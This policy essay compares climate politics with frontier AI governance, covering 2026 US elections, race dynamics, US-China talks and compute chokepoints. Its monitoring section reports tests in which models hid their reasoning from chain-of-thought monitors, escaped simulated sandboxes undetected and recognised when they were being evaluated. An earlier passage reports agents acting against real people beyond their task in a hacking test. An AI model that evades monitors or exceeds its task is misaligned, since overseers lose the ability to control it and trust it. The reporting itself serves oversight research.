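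Restricting AI also has drawbacks that voters can see. People use the products, and the investment supports construction and share prices. *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* (Irwin, Hashim and Ford, 2026) reported that technology shares fell after the Democrats won the congressional elections of November 2026, because investors feared that fewer data centres would be built. But many voters do not connect data centres with anything they value. When the Republican pollster Brent Buchanan told focus groups that data centres help to run satellite navigation and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked well enough without new ones (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

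| | Climate policy | Rules on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Visible cost of acting | Higher fuel and heating bills | Lower share prices, less construction, slower new products |
| Visible harm if nobody acts | Floods, fires and heatwaves, some of which would happen anyway | Electricity bills, unwanted buildings, fears about jobs and children |
| Main benefit of acting | Less warming decades later, mostly for other people | No catastrophe, though there might never have been one |

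It is harder for a government to take credit for preventing an AI catastrophe than for cutting emissions. With emissions, it can at least count tonnes of carbon dioxide and multiply them by the estimated damage per tonne, as Canada's government did. There is no comparable unit for a slightly lower chance of losing control of an AI system, and many voters and experts doubt that the chance was ever large.

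### AI in the 2026 midterm elections

Polls from the November 2026 elections seem to give conflicting evidence on the common worry that voters hardly think about AI risk. In the survey by Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, only 1% of voters said AI was what drove their vote, the lowest of any option. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that over half of voters called data centres a major factor, though they were not the most crucial issue. The results probably differ because the polls asked different questions. Somebody who votes mainly on the cost of living can also count data centres as a major factor, especially if they seem to be raising electricity bills.

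Local ballots give clearer evidence, because people voted on data centres alone. Opponents of development won 40 of 41 contests. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped builders. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in these votes. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) cites a Gallup poll from May, before the votes, which found that seven in ten Americans would oppose an AI data centre in their own community.

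Results for candidates are harder to interpret. In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews unseated the Republican senator Graham after running advertisements that called the senator "Data Center Darline" and accused her of caring more about a data centre than about living costs. Chow (2026) concluded in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that anger over data centres helped to shape key races. Newsweek had scored every member of Congress on AI policy, and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans to lose their seats counted as "boosters". It is hard to tell whether being a booster hurt them without knowing what share of the Republicans who kept their seats were also boosters.

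The campaign groups provide a better test, because some of them backed both parties. Gage (2026), in *The AI factions*, describes three camps:

- *Leading the Future*, an industry network with money from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, lost all three competitive general-election contests that it picked.
- *Public First*, a safety network that received $40 million from the AI company Anthropic, backed candidates in both parties. Its Democrats won and most of its Republicans lost.
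- *Two populist groups*, which object mainly to the power of AI companies, targeted ten candidates between them, all of whom lost.

Gage warns that most of the populists' targets were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Public First's results also fit a Democratic wave better than a vote on AI safety. In Florida's 25th district, the Republican it supported lost to a Democrat supported by Leading the Future. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Public First nevertheless described the election as "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

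Politicians may draw the same lesson even if it is wrong. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, 2026) argued that AI had decided few votes outside certain local races and ballot measures, but that members of Congress would now be less afraid of the industry's money. Hashim expected Congress to pass a law in early 2027 requiring testing and approval of the most powerful models. The bill would still need some Republican votes in the Senate and President Trump's signature.

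So voters were paying attention to AI in autumn 2026, but they talked most about buildings, bills and jobs. None of these results measures how many people were thinking about a catastrophe when they voted.

### Do everyday grievances help with catastrophic risk?

Anger about a data centre may express a wider unease. Persily thought people's broader anxieties about AI affected how they saw the buildings. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, heard voters complain less about any particular effect of AI than about a world changing too fast for them to control. People who feel that way might also welcome rules for the most dangerous models. The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan argues in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (2026) that voters backed guardrails on AI. Her essay appeared in a series with a poll in which voters wanted the next president to support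 a slowdown.

Some measures would serve both purposes. Nick Penniman, who runs the political reform group Issue One, called for product-liability rules and a federal agency able to evaluate AI systems before release. Such an agency could check a model both for its effects on children and for its usefulness to someone developing a biological weapon.

Many popular remedies, however, would do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. A law that made data centres pay for their own power would lower bills without changing the models. Persily said that existing liability law could deal with some specific harms but would be inadequate for existential risk, so Congress could satisfy many angry voters without addressing that risk. Irwin and colleagues expect the Democrats to divide over what to do, since they won with little consensus and now have to pass policies that affect how voters feel in their daily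 lives. Few voters will notice a safety test. Healy and Malhotra found the same problem with flood control, and it gives legislators a reason to start with other policies.

Opposition to data centres could slow frontier AI even without a safety law. Hashim writes that after the election, Goldman Sachs warned investors about temporary bans that might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in American data-centre capacity. Less compute could mean slower progress and more time for safety research. But companies might build in other states or countries, and the extra time would help only if somebody used it. Voters' grievances have made it easier to pass some kind of AI law, but whether it covers catastrophic risk depends more on its drafters than on voters.

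### How the AI lobby differs from the fossil-fuel lobby

Coal and oil companies own mines, wells and power stations that lose value when governments cut emissions, and for years some of them paid for campaigns that cast doubt on climate science. Unusually for an industry facing regulation, several executives of leading AI companies have publicly warned about job losses and other dangers of their own products. Persily thought these warnings had reinforced people's anxieties.

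The AI industry also pays for campaigns on both sides. Leading the Future argues that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and wants one federal law to override state laws. Public First wants binding rules for the leading developers. By Gage's count, safety and populist groups spent $44.4 million and industry groups $27.9 million. Those figures come from official filings of independent campaign spending up to 6 November, and broader totals are much larger. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, puts combined spending by cryptocurrency and AI groups at $250 million. None of these figures include companies' spending on lobbying officials directly.

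Organised resistance to AI rules therefore looks weaker, for now, than resistance to climate policy was. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported shortly before the election that AI campaign groups were changing tactics because voters in both parties were hostile. The new tactics could still defeat strong rules. Penniman described the industry's message as inviting regulation, provided that nobody did "too much". Leading the Future finished the election with more than $20 million unspent and plans to continue through 2028, and Hale's point that opponents need only one victory applies here too.

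### Whether warnings lead to lasting policy

A disaster can make a hidden danger visible for a time. In January 2005 experts described flood defences in California's Central Valley as a "ticking time bomb", but large-scale repairs began only after Hurricane Katrina flooded New Orleans that August. The following year, 64% of California's voters approved $4.1 billion of bonds for flood control. Healy and Malhotra note that the measure won majorities even in Los Angeles and Orange counties, although most of the work would not directly protect people there.

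In New Orleans itself, interest in flood protection soon declined. In late 2006, 30% of residents named repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls as one of the top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% of the city's voters ranked flood protection first. The first question allowed two answers and the second only one, so the true fall was smaller, though probably still large. Something similar happened after Hurricane Betsy in 1965. The federal government began a programme to improve the city's defences and planned to finish in 1978, but the date slipped to 1991 and then to 2008, so the work was incomplete when Katrina struck.

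Less famous disasters have even less effect. Healy and Malhotra found that counties with more disaster damage did not later receive significantly more preparedness spending. Living with a threat doesn't seem to change people's minds either. Americans in hurricane zones and fire-prone parts of northern California have been no more willing to pay for preparedness than people who face little danger, perhaps because relief is the help they are used to seeing. Climate change makes many kinds of extreme weather more common, but this evidence gives little reason to think that bad weather alone will produce lasting support for prevention.

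Airport security after the attacks of 11 September 2001 is an exception. Healy and Malhotra attribute the heavy investment in it to its visibility, and suggest that governments may even have done too much. A warning may have a longer effect when people keep seeing the response to it, but that response is not necessarily the most useful one.

AI has already produced warnings. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported an incident in August 2026 in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) took sustained action against real people during a test of hacking ability. This was not part of their task. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) calls this one of several such incidents across the sector. The institute paused its riskiest tests, tightened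 the agents' internet access, began monitoring tests in real time and reconsidered their design. It resumed most testing within about two months.

The response was quick, but it came from the organisation that had the accident, required no election or new law, and did not bind anyone else. Incidents in a test also compete for voters' attention with data centres near their homes. An AI accident bad enough to hold the public's attention for years might do harm that no later policy could repair, so governments cannot rely on learning from a disaster like Hurricane Katrina.

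### When the danger becomes harder to observe

A small warning is useful only if somebody notices it. Developers often use one AI model to monitor another by checking its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes as it works. In December 2026, AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that several of the properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. In the technical paper behind that finding, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) write that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

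*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (ifeng), describes the main tests. In one, models had to solve mathematics problems without writing down any working. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while earlier models had managed only problems that would take about six. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning cannot catch a plan that the model never writes down. Recent models were also better at leaving specified things out of their written reasoning when researchers told them to, though they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words.

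AISI also asked models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are closed environments that limit what a model can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without raising an alarm, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of its runs in which the model refused to try, and AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off. A newer model that AISI calls DERWENT scored 32%. Monitors caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. The test measured what models can do when instructed, so it doesn't show how often they would try to escape in ordinary use.

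Researchers at OpenAI expect the trend to continue. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Pachocki and colleagues (2026) studied whether different parts of training make a model easier or harder to monitor through its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes down. Models that were better at predicting text before any further training were also better at reasoning without writing anything down. Later training, whether by trial and error or on text from other models, could give a model more control over what its written reasoning contained. These two abilities are imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but Pachocki and colleagues conclude that more intelligent systems will be harder to monitor this way.

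Climate change, by contrast, becomes easier to distinguish from natural variation as warming continues, and a thermometer reads the same whether or not anyone is checking it. With AI, the evidence could get worse as the danger grows. In one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated in 96% of runs, which makes its good behaviour in the test less reassuring. A government might then see fewer incidents and wrongly conclude it could spend less on prevention. This part of the trap is worse for AI, because patience and better forecasts of the harm would not help a government that cannot observe what the systems are doing. AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehaviour is difficult to hide or takes long reasoning, but it sees no sign that the decline will reverse by itself.

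## What a country gains by refusing to cooperate

A government that sees a danger clearly, and whose voters would reward it for acting, could still do nothing because of what it expects other countries to do. Suppose two countries can each spend $10 billion on cutting emissions, and each cut prevents $16 billion of climate damage, half of it in each country. The table shows the results in billions of dollars, with country A's first.

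| | B cuts | B does not cut |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts** | +6, +6 | −2, +8 |
| **A does not cut** | +8, −2 | 0, 0 |

Whatever B does, A is $2 billion better off if it does not cut, and B is in the same position. So neither cuts, and both end with nothing when they could have had $6 billion each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both would prefer that both cooperated. A country that refuses is free-riding, because it still gets half the benefit of its neighbour's cut. The payoffs in the table don't depend on timing, so the two governments would face the same choice if the damage were due next week.

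Cooperation gets harder as the number of countries grows. If ten equal countries share the $16 billion benefit, a country that cuts emissions alone spends $10 billion to get $1.6 billion back, a net loss of $8.4 billion, although each would gain $6 billion if all ten cut. The economist Scott Barrett, in a chapter of the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006), explains that a government can solve such problems at home by taxing its citizens and regulating its factories. No world government can do that to states, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, with penalties that deter cheats and that the other members would be willing to carry out. Two countries can manage this, because if one resumes polluting, the other does better by resuming too. In a large group, members who stop cutting emissions to punish one defector mostly hurt themselves. When the United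 States stayed out of the Kyoto Protocol, the climate treaty of 1997, other countries implemented it anyway.

### Do countries really free-ride on climate?

Free-riding is the standard explanation for weak climate policy, but Aklin and Mildenberger (2018), in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma*, found little evidence for it. They argued that if the theory were right, governments would match one another's policies and do nothing until a treaty restrained free-riders. Statistics, archives and interviews gave little support to either prediction. They think conflict within each country better explains what governments have done. Climate policy creates winners and losers, and a coal region loses its jobs whether or not other countries close their mines. BloombergQuint's *All Politics Is Local, Including Climate Politics* reports their view that thirty years of climate diplomacy have focused too much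 on cheats.

Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied in *Comment* that the standard models make neither prediction, so the tests can't show whether the models are right. The table above supports them on the first prediction. A has no reason to copy B, because A does better by not cutting whatever B does. On the second, Barrett observes that the first few cuts cost almost nothing, so a country may make them for its own benefit without a treaty and free-ride on the rest. Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) answered in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics* that evidence for free-riding is still missing. Showing that a theory has survived a bad test does not supply that evidence.

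The history of Kyoto can support either side. Most countries went ahead without the United States, as Aklin and Mildenberger would expect. But Barrett thinks the American refusal influenced Australia, which also declined to ratify, and Canada, which hesitated before it did. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) reports three experiments in ten high-emitting countries, in which only unconditional pledges raised public support for ambitious policy abroad. People therefore seem to respond to what foreigners promise, but not to the conditional offers that a prisoner's dilemma seems to call for.

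Both explanations can also apply at once. Canada ended its fuel charge because of worries about the cost of living, which fits the domestic explanation. But most of the charge's climate benefit went abroad, so fewer Canadians had a reason to defend it.

AI policy also has domestic losers. Companies that expect to lose money from a rule have reason to repeat Leading the Future's argument that regulation helps China, whether or not it is true. If conflict at home were the only obstacle to regulation, an agreement with China would not remove it, because the industry would find another objection.

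### Why the climate game may change and the AI game may not

The blogger act65 (2025) argues in *Why AGI is not like climate change* that cooperation problems usually get easier with time, but that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most of what people can do, is an exception. Overfishing and climate change begin as prisoner's dilemmas and turn into stag hunts. In a stag hunt, two hunters can catch a stag only together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each does best by hunting the stag if the other does, and by settling for a hare if not, so they need only confidence in each other to cooperate.

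Repetition is one cause of the change. If the two countries in the first table face their choice every year, each can go on cutting emissions only as long as the other does. If both keep cutting, each gains $60 billion over ten years. A country that cheats gains $8 billion in the first year and nothing after that. Cheating makes sense only if a country expects the other to cheat, or if it values next year's money at less than a quarter of this year's. Short-termism therefore makes free-riding worse in climate policy.

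The other cause act65 gives is accumulating damage, but its effect is less straightforward. If each cut prevented $24 billion of damage instead of $16 billion, either of the two countries would get back $12 billion for the $10 billion it spent, so it would cut even if it didn't trust the other. With ten countries, each would get back only $2.4 billion and would keep free-riding. Barrett points out that countries may even do less when others do more, because less damage remains. Barrett sees more hope in technology. Once enough countries have adopted a clean technology, the others may benefit from adopting it too, without any need for enforcement.

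With AGI, act65 expects the dilemma to remain. The table ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst) for country A, country B and humanity, in that order.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3, 4 | 1, 4, 2 |
| **A races** | 4, 1, 2 | 2, 2, 1 |

In act65's long-run table for climate, the top left cell is 4, 4, 4, because a stable climate is worth more to each country than anything it could gain by polluting alone. Free-riding on climate saves a country money but gives it no power over the countries that paid. A country that races to AGI, however, might end military competition on its own terms and collect most of the income from automation, while the loser fears permanent irrelevance. act65 adds that these beliefs affect the outcome if decision-makers hold them, even if they are false. Racing also affects safety work directly, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists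 release before adequate testing among its effects.

The things that help countries cooperate on fishing or carbon emissions have no obvious counterpart in AI. An overfished sea benefits no one, whereas a lead in AI may grow as a country uses it. Countries also don't see their rivals' safety failures. And they may have only one chance to cooperate, if whoever develops advanced AI first can make the advantage permanent.

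The assumption that the race has only one round is the weakest of these, and act65 attributes it to the most pessimistic models. So far no AI model has ended the contest, and the other side has had time to respond to each release. If that continues, the United States and China could punish each other's defections year by year, and Barrett's reasoning about two-country agreements suggests that they could do so more credibly than the many parties to a climate treaty.

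The superpowers reached some agreements on nuclear weapons, even though those weapons also offered a lasting advantage. Agreement on AGI may be harder to reach. A country that suffered a nuclear attack could retaliate, but act65 doubts that the loser of an AGI race could. Other countries can detect the tremors from a nuclear test more easily than they can detect a model being trained inside a data centre. There may also be only years to negotiate over AGI, compared with decades during the Cold War.

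### How the chance of losing control changes the choice

The same essay contains a strong argument against its own table. A country wins the race only if it can control the AI it builds, and rushing makes that less likely.

The rankings cannot show how large the danger must be to change a country's decision, but an example with invented numbers can. Suppose winning the race outright is worth 100 to a country, coming second is worth 20, and sharing the technology safely after both hold back is worth 70. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, which is worth 60 on average. If either country loses control, both get 0. To keep things simple, the chance of this is at first the same whether one country races or both do.

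| Chance of losing control | If B holds back: A races / holds back | If B races: A races / holds back | How sure A must be of B before holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100 / 70 | 60 / 20 | Certainty is not enough |
| 10% | 90 / 70 | 54 / 18 | Certainty is not enough |
| 40% | 60 / 70 | 36 / 12 | 71% |
| 50% | 50 / 70 | 30 / 10 | 50% |
| 70% | 30 / 70 | 18 / 6 | 23% |

If the risk of catastrophe is below 30%, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and A races whatever B does. Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20% would therefore not deter it. Above 30%, the game is a stag hunt, and A prefers to hold back if B does. But in every row, A still races if it expects B to, because B's racing exposes A to the catastrophe anyway and A may as well try to win. Convincing both governments of the danger would therefore make an agreement possible but not certain.

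The 30% cutoff comes from the gap between the value of winning and the value of sharing. If sharing were worth 95, the cutoff would fall to 5%. A government that mainly wanted medicines and higher incomes might well value sharing that highly, since extra wealth adds little for a country that is already rich. One that wanted military security might value sharing far less, because it would have to keep trusting its rival.

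The two governments may also disagree about the danger. If one puts the chance of disaster at 5% and races, the other will race too, even if it puts the chance at 50%. act65 therefore wants evidence of failures to become common knowledge, meaning each side knows the other has seen it and drawn the same conclusion.

### Which kind of public good is AI safety?

A global public good benefits every country, including those that did nothing to provide it. Barrett distinguishes three kinds by how countries' efforts combine, and AI involves two that differ from the climate case.

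How much emissions cuts limit warming depends on their total. A tonne saved in Norway does as much good as a tonne saved in India, so a group of willing countries can reduce warming even if others refuse. But cuts raise costs for those countries' own industries, and some polluting production moves to countries without them, which partly offsets the reduction.

With a weakest-link good, the country that does least determines what everybody gets. Barrett's clearest example is smallpox eradication, which one negligent country could have undone. Restraint in AI looks similar. If a single uncontrolled system could endanger the whole world, everyone's safety depends on the least careful developer able to build one.

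The last country with smallpox had a strong reason to eradicate it, because eradication would permanently end the cost of vaccination. But when every other country is holding back on AI, the last one has the most to gain from racing, at least while it thinks the risk is low. Barrett's *Why cooperate?* covers mutual restraint, or what states ought not to do, in a separate chapter from weakest links, and AI restraint has features of both.

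Even with the incentives in its favour, the smallpox campaign nearly failed. Outside aid came to about $100 million, and the world saved some $1.35 billion a year. The United States alone saved $150 million a year, enough to repay all the outside aid in about eight months. Yet the programme was short of money throughout and depended on lucky political developments.

The third kind of good needs only a single best effort. American researchers developed both polio vaccines with money from a charity, the March of Dimes, and countries around the world now use them. Barrett expects a country to supply such a good alone when it would gain more than the full cost, though rich countries may each wait for another to pay.

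A single country can usefully fund much AI safety research alone, because one laboratory's method for detecting deception in a model could protect everyone. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, even a very small reduction in the risk of catastrophe would justify the cost to the United States. The United States needs neither a treaty nor China's help to fund this work, so the AI race is a poor excuse for not doing it.

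Research can succeed through one country's effort, but adoption of the results still depends on the weakest link. Unlike a vaccine, a safety measure that delays a model by six months might put the country that uses it at a disadvantage. Barrett also puts defence against bioterrorism in the weakest-link group. Since no country can rely on the others to prevent an attack, Barrett expects each to spend less on prevention and more on limiting the damage, for instance by stockpiling vaccines. Governments worried about AI-assisted biological weapons may make the same choice.

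### Do the United States and China think they are racing?

The American government has left little doubt. "Whoever wins with AI wins," President Trump told reporters in September 2026, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). That is almost a statement of the top prize in act65's table. In the spring, a White House memo by Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI, as Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reports. (If the charge is true, it also suggests that the prize is smaller than Trump thinks, because a winner whose rivals can copy its models will not stay ahead for long.)

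At the White House summit on 24 September, President Xi Jinping spoke of a responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", while Trump argued for unrestricted development to preserve the American lead. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) calls this the first time the two leaders had jointly addressed warnings that AI could threaten humanity. According to China's official account, described in Stan's *‘Always under human control’* (2026), Xi offered to work with the United States to prevent the misuse of AI. But China also complains that American controls on chip exports hold back its companies.

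Statements like these are weak evidence because leaders can make them without giving anything up. Xi's would suit a country that is behind and wants its rival to slow down just as well as one that wants both sides to slow down. Trump's public refusals may be partly a bargaining tactic. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two governments had just held their first AI dialogue while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

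The United States and China signed nothing at their talks in May, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). In September, they agreed to hold regular exchanges on the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for reporting incidents. The White House called the exchanges a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using Trump's preferred term, while China's State Council called them an "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

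A channel for reporting incidents is useful to both countries even if they race at full speed, since each would want to know if the other's system had escaped. Barrett compares such cases to the languages that pilots and air traffic controllers use, where nobody gains by breaking a rule that everyone has agreed on. The agreement is therefore little evidence of whether either government would slow down. By mid-November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was saying that either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public information on who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If the channel works, its most valuable result may be the shared evidence of failures that act65 thinks could change the game.

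The companies have behaved less like players in a prisoner's dilemma than their governments have. In September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also scaled back development, writing that American competitive pressure should never justify recklessness. In a strict dilemma, slowing down first is a mistake. Perhaps both executives think the chance of losing control is high, or think they are far enough ahead of Chinese companies to pause without losing much, though Amodei warned that those companies might eventually pull ahead.

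The US and Chinese governments both seem to believe that they are competing for something valuable and that they share some of the dangers. Sarah Kreps, who directs the Tech Policy Institute at Cornell University, told ABC News that this combination makes it very difficult for them to take aggressive action together. Campbell's *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (2026) likewise considers a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but sees room for narrower cooperation on the worst risks. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) adds that each country sees the other as the problem, which is about the worst belief players in a stag hunt could have.

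### Checking what the other side is doing

Rivals with little trust in each other can still cooperate if they can check on each other. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five international security arrangements and concluded that verification was essential. The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no formal inspections, and kept a weapons programme secret until defectors exposed it. Under START I, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, each side could keep inspectors at certain facilities day and night to search any vehicle large enough to hold a missile or other item limited by the treaty.

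The United States rejected a proposed inspection system for biological weapons partly to protect companies' proprietary information. An AI agreement would meet the same objection, since AI developers guard their models at least as closely. Countries can also stop inspections they have agreed to. Russia suspended its part in New START, its nuclear arms treaty with the United States, in 2023 because of Western support for Ukraine, though both countries said they would keep to the limits on warheads. Monitoring compute is the option act65 puts first, because racing requires a lot of compute and data centres are hard to hide.

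### Would a far-sighted government still race?

A government might still race even if it cared only about its own citizens and looked decades ahead. A patient government worries more about losing control of AI in ten years' time, but also about decades of subordination to a rival. Doubling every value in the illustration changes none of the choices. Patience changes the decision mainly when the rewards of racing come before the harms, for example when investment and share prices rise before an election and an accident happens after it. A short-sighted government will then race more than its own voters' interests justify.

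Concern for future generations makes a larger difference. If a government counted loss of control as −1,000 instead of 0, because extinction would also prevent all later lives, it would start a race against a restrained rival only if the risk were below 2.7%, rather than 30%. If the rival were already racing, at a 10% risk of disaster, a government that ignored later generations would join unless that raised the risk above 70%, while one that counted them would stay out and accept second place if joining raised it above about 13%.

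Even a far-sighted government could end up racing, most plausibly if it could not inspect its rival, did not trust it, and believed that joining the race added little danger. But it would try to avoid that position. Inspection methods take years to develop, and a government can start funding them, along with safety research, without its rival's consent. Governments that put off this work are making the same short-termist mistake as in climate policy, even if racing is rational by the time they race.

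## The few companies and factories that frontier AI depends on

An agreement is easier to negotiate when it involves few parties, and easier to check when there are few places to inspect. Climate policy is more manageable in these respects than the number of countries suggests. China, the United States, India, the European Union, Russia and Indonesia produced 62% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions in 2025, according to Pollution Online's *Six Of The 16 Major Emitters Reduced Their Emissions In 2025* (2026). Inside Climate News' *Half of Fossil Fuel Carbon Emissions in 2024 Came From 32 Companies* reports that 32 companies accounted for half of fossil fuel carbon emissions in 2024, down from 38 five years earlier.

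Advanced AI is even more concentrated. Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle own over 70% of the world's AI compute, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the resources behind AI. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, a common research unit that counts how many of Nvidia's H100 chips could do the same amount of arithmetic.

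| | Emissions | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Leading country | China, 29.5% | United States, over 70% (five companies alone) |
| China's share | 29.5% | Just over 5% |
| One leading company | Coal India, about 4% | Google, about 25% |
| Companies that make up half | 32 | At most four |

China's share of emissions comes from Argus Media's *Global GHG emissions reached fresh high in 2025* (2026). The company figures cover only fossil carbon dioxide and include emissions from fuel that customers burned. Eco-Business' *Asian state-owned companies dominate global carbon emissions* links Coal India, the second-largest producer, to 1.51 billion tonnes.

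Companies that build frontier models often rent their chips from other companies, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Epoch AI estimates that together they probably used less than half of the world's supply. A newcomer with enough money could therefore rent a lot of compute, and a regulator that watched only these five labs might miss the newcomer.

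### Small groups and the power to block

Suppose each party to a proposed agreement has a 90% chance of accepting it, whatever the others do. The chance that all of them accept is 81% with two parties, 59% with five, 35% with ten, and about one in a billion with 195 countries. Real governments influence each other, so the true odds differ, but an agreement that needs everyone's consent gets harder to reach as the group grows.

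Each refusal to cooperate also matters more in a small group, especially when safety depends on the least careful member. If India, which produces 8.3% of greenhouse gas emissions, refused to cut them, other countries could still eliminate most of the world's emissions, but one of five leading AI labs could undo the caution of the other four.

The first plan to control nuclear technology failed because the Soviet Union rejected it. The United States proposed this Baruch Plan after the Second World War, and it would have had an international organisation control the raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews work arguing that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. The Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when each superpower could destroy the other and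 both wanted to stop the weapons spreading. A freeze on AI compute at present levels would invite the same objection from China, whose companies own about a twentieth of that compute.

### The chip supply chain

A compute chokepoint is a stage of the chip supply chain with so few suppliers that controlling it limits who can build frontier AI. The chain has several:

1. *Lithography machines* use light to print circuits onto silicon. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial supplier of machines that use it. Export controls keep the advanced machines out of China, and Epoch AI thinks Chinese versions are unlikely before 2030.
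2. *Fabrication* turns a design into working chips. TSMC in Taiwan dominates this stage. The process it will use for Nvidia's Rubin chips fits about 224 million transistors into a square millimetre, twice as many as the best process in mass production at SMIC, China's leading manufacturer.
3. *Memory* has to supply data fast enough to keep the processor busy. AI chips use stacks of it called high-bandwidth memory, which comes mainly from SK Hynix, the long-time leader, and Samsung in South Korea, and from Micron in the United States.
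4. *Chip design* is Nvidia's business. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to ship 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, and Huawei, its main Chinese rival, to produce 880,000. Google designs its own chips and is the largest owner of AI compute.
5. *Data centres* house the chips and supply them with power and cooling. The five big American owners increased their share of the world's AI compute from 63% in early 2024 to 71% at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI.

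Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, observes that many steps in the supply chain for frontier AI have only one to three companies. By comparison, each sensitive good on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a body of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers.

A country that designs its own chips can still depend on foreign companies for the other stages of production. Engineers who took apart the Ascend 910C, Huawei's leading chip of 2025, found processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei had stockpiled or smuggled many of these parts, and Epoch AI assumes it will use up the stockpile in 2026.

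### What makes compute governable

The chips that train AI models are physical objects, so outsiders can estimate how many there are, whereas a model is a file that anyone who has it can copy. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite photographs to make such an estimate for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia. Computers turn their electricity into heat, so the type, size and number of cooling units on a roof indicate how much power the computers inside can use. The paper estimates 286 megawatts for four buildings, and excludes similar buildings in another zone because they had too little cooling for AI chips.

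Converting power to compute meant using estimates of Huawei's sales to work out which chips probably filled the racks. The result was 81,000 H100-equivalents in operation, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That is precise enough to spot a large undeclared site, but not to enforce a tight limit.

Belfield describes a proposal for inspectors to look for undeclared training runs by sending cryptographic challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip that doesn't answer in time may be busy with such a run. Inspectors would learn only whether the chip is in use and nothing about the computation, which partly addresses companies' fear of losing trade secrets. A registry of chips with unique identification numbers would let inspectors check that none had disappeared.

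These methods verify how much computing someone does, but governments still have to judge from that how dangerous a model might be. Several have given extra scrutiny to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Belfield admits that regulating capabilities would be more direct, but developers often discover those only after training.

Compute is also excludable (suppliers can refuse to sell it) and hard to replace. Belfield estimates that the largest training run possible in 2030 might need 5 gigawatts of power and tens of millions of H100-equivalents, which no start-up could assemble unnoticed.

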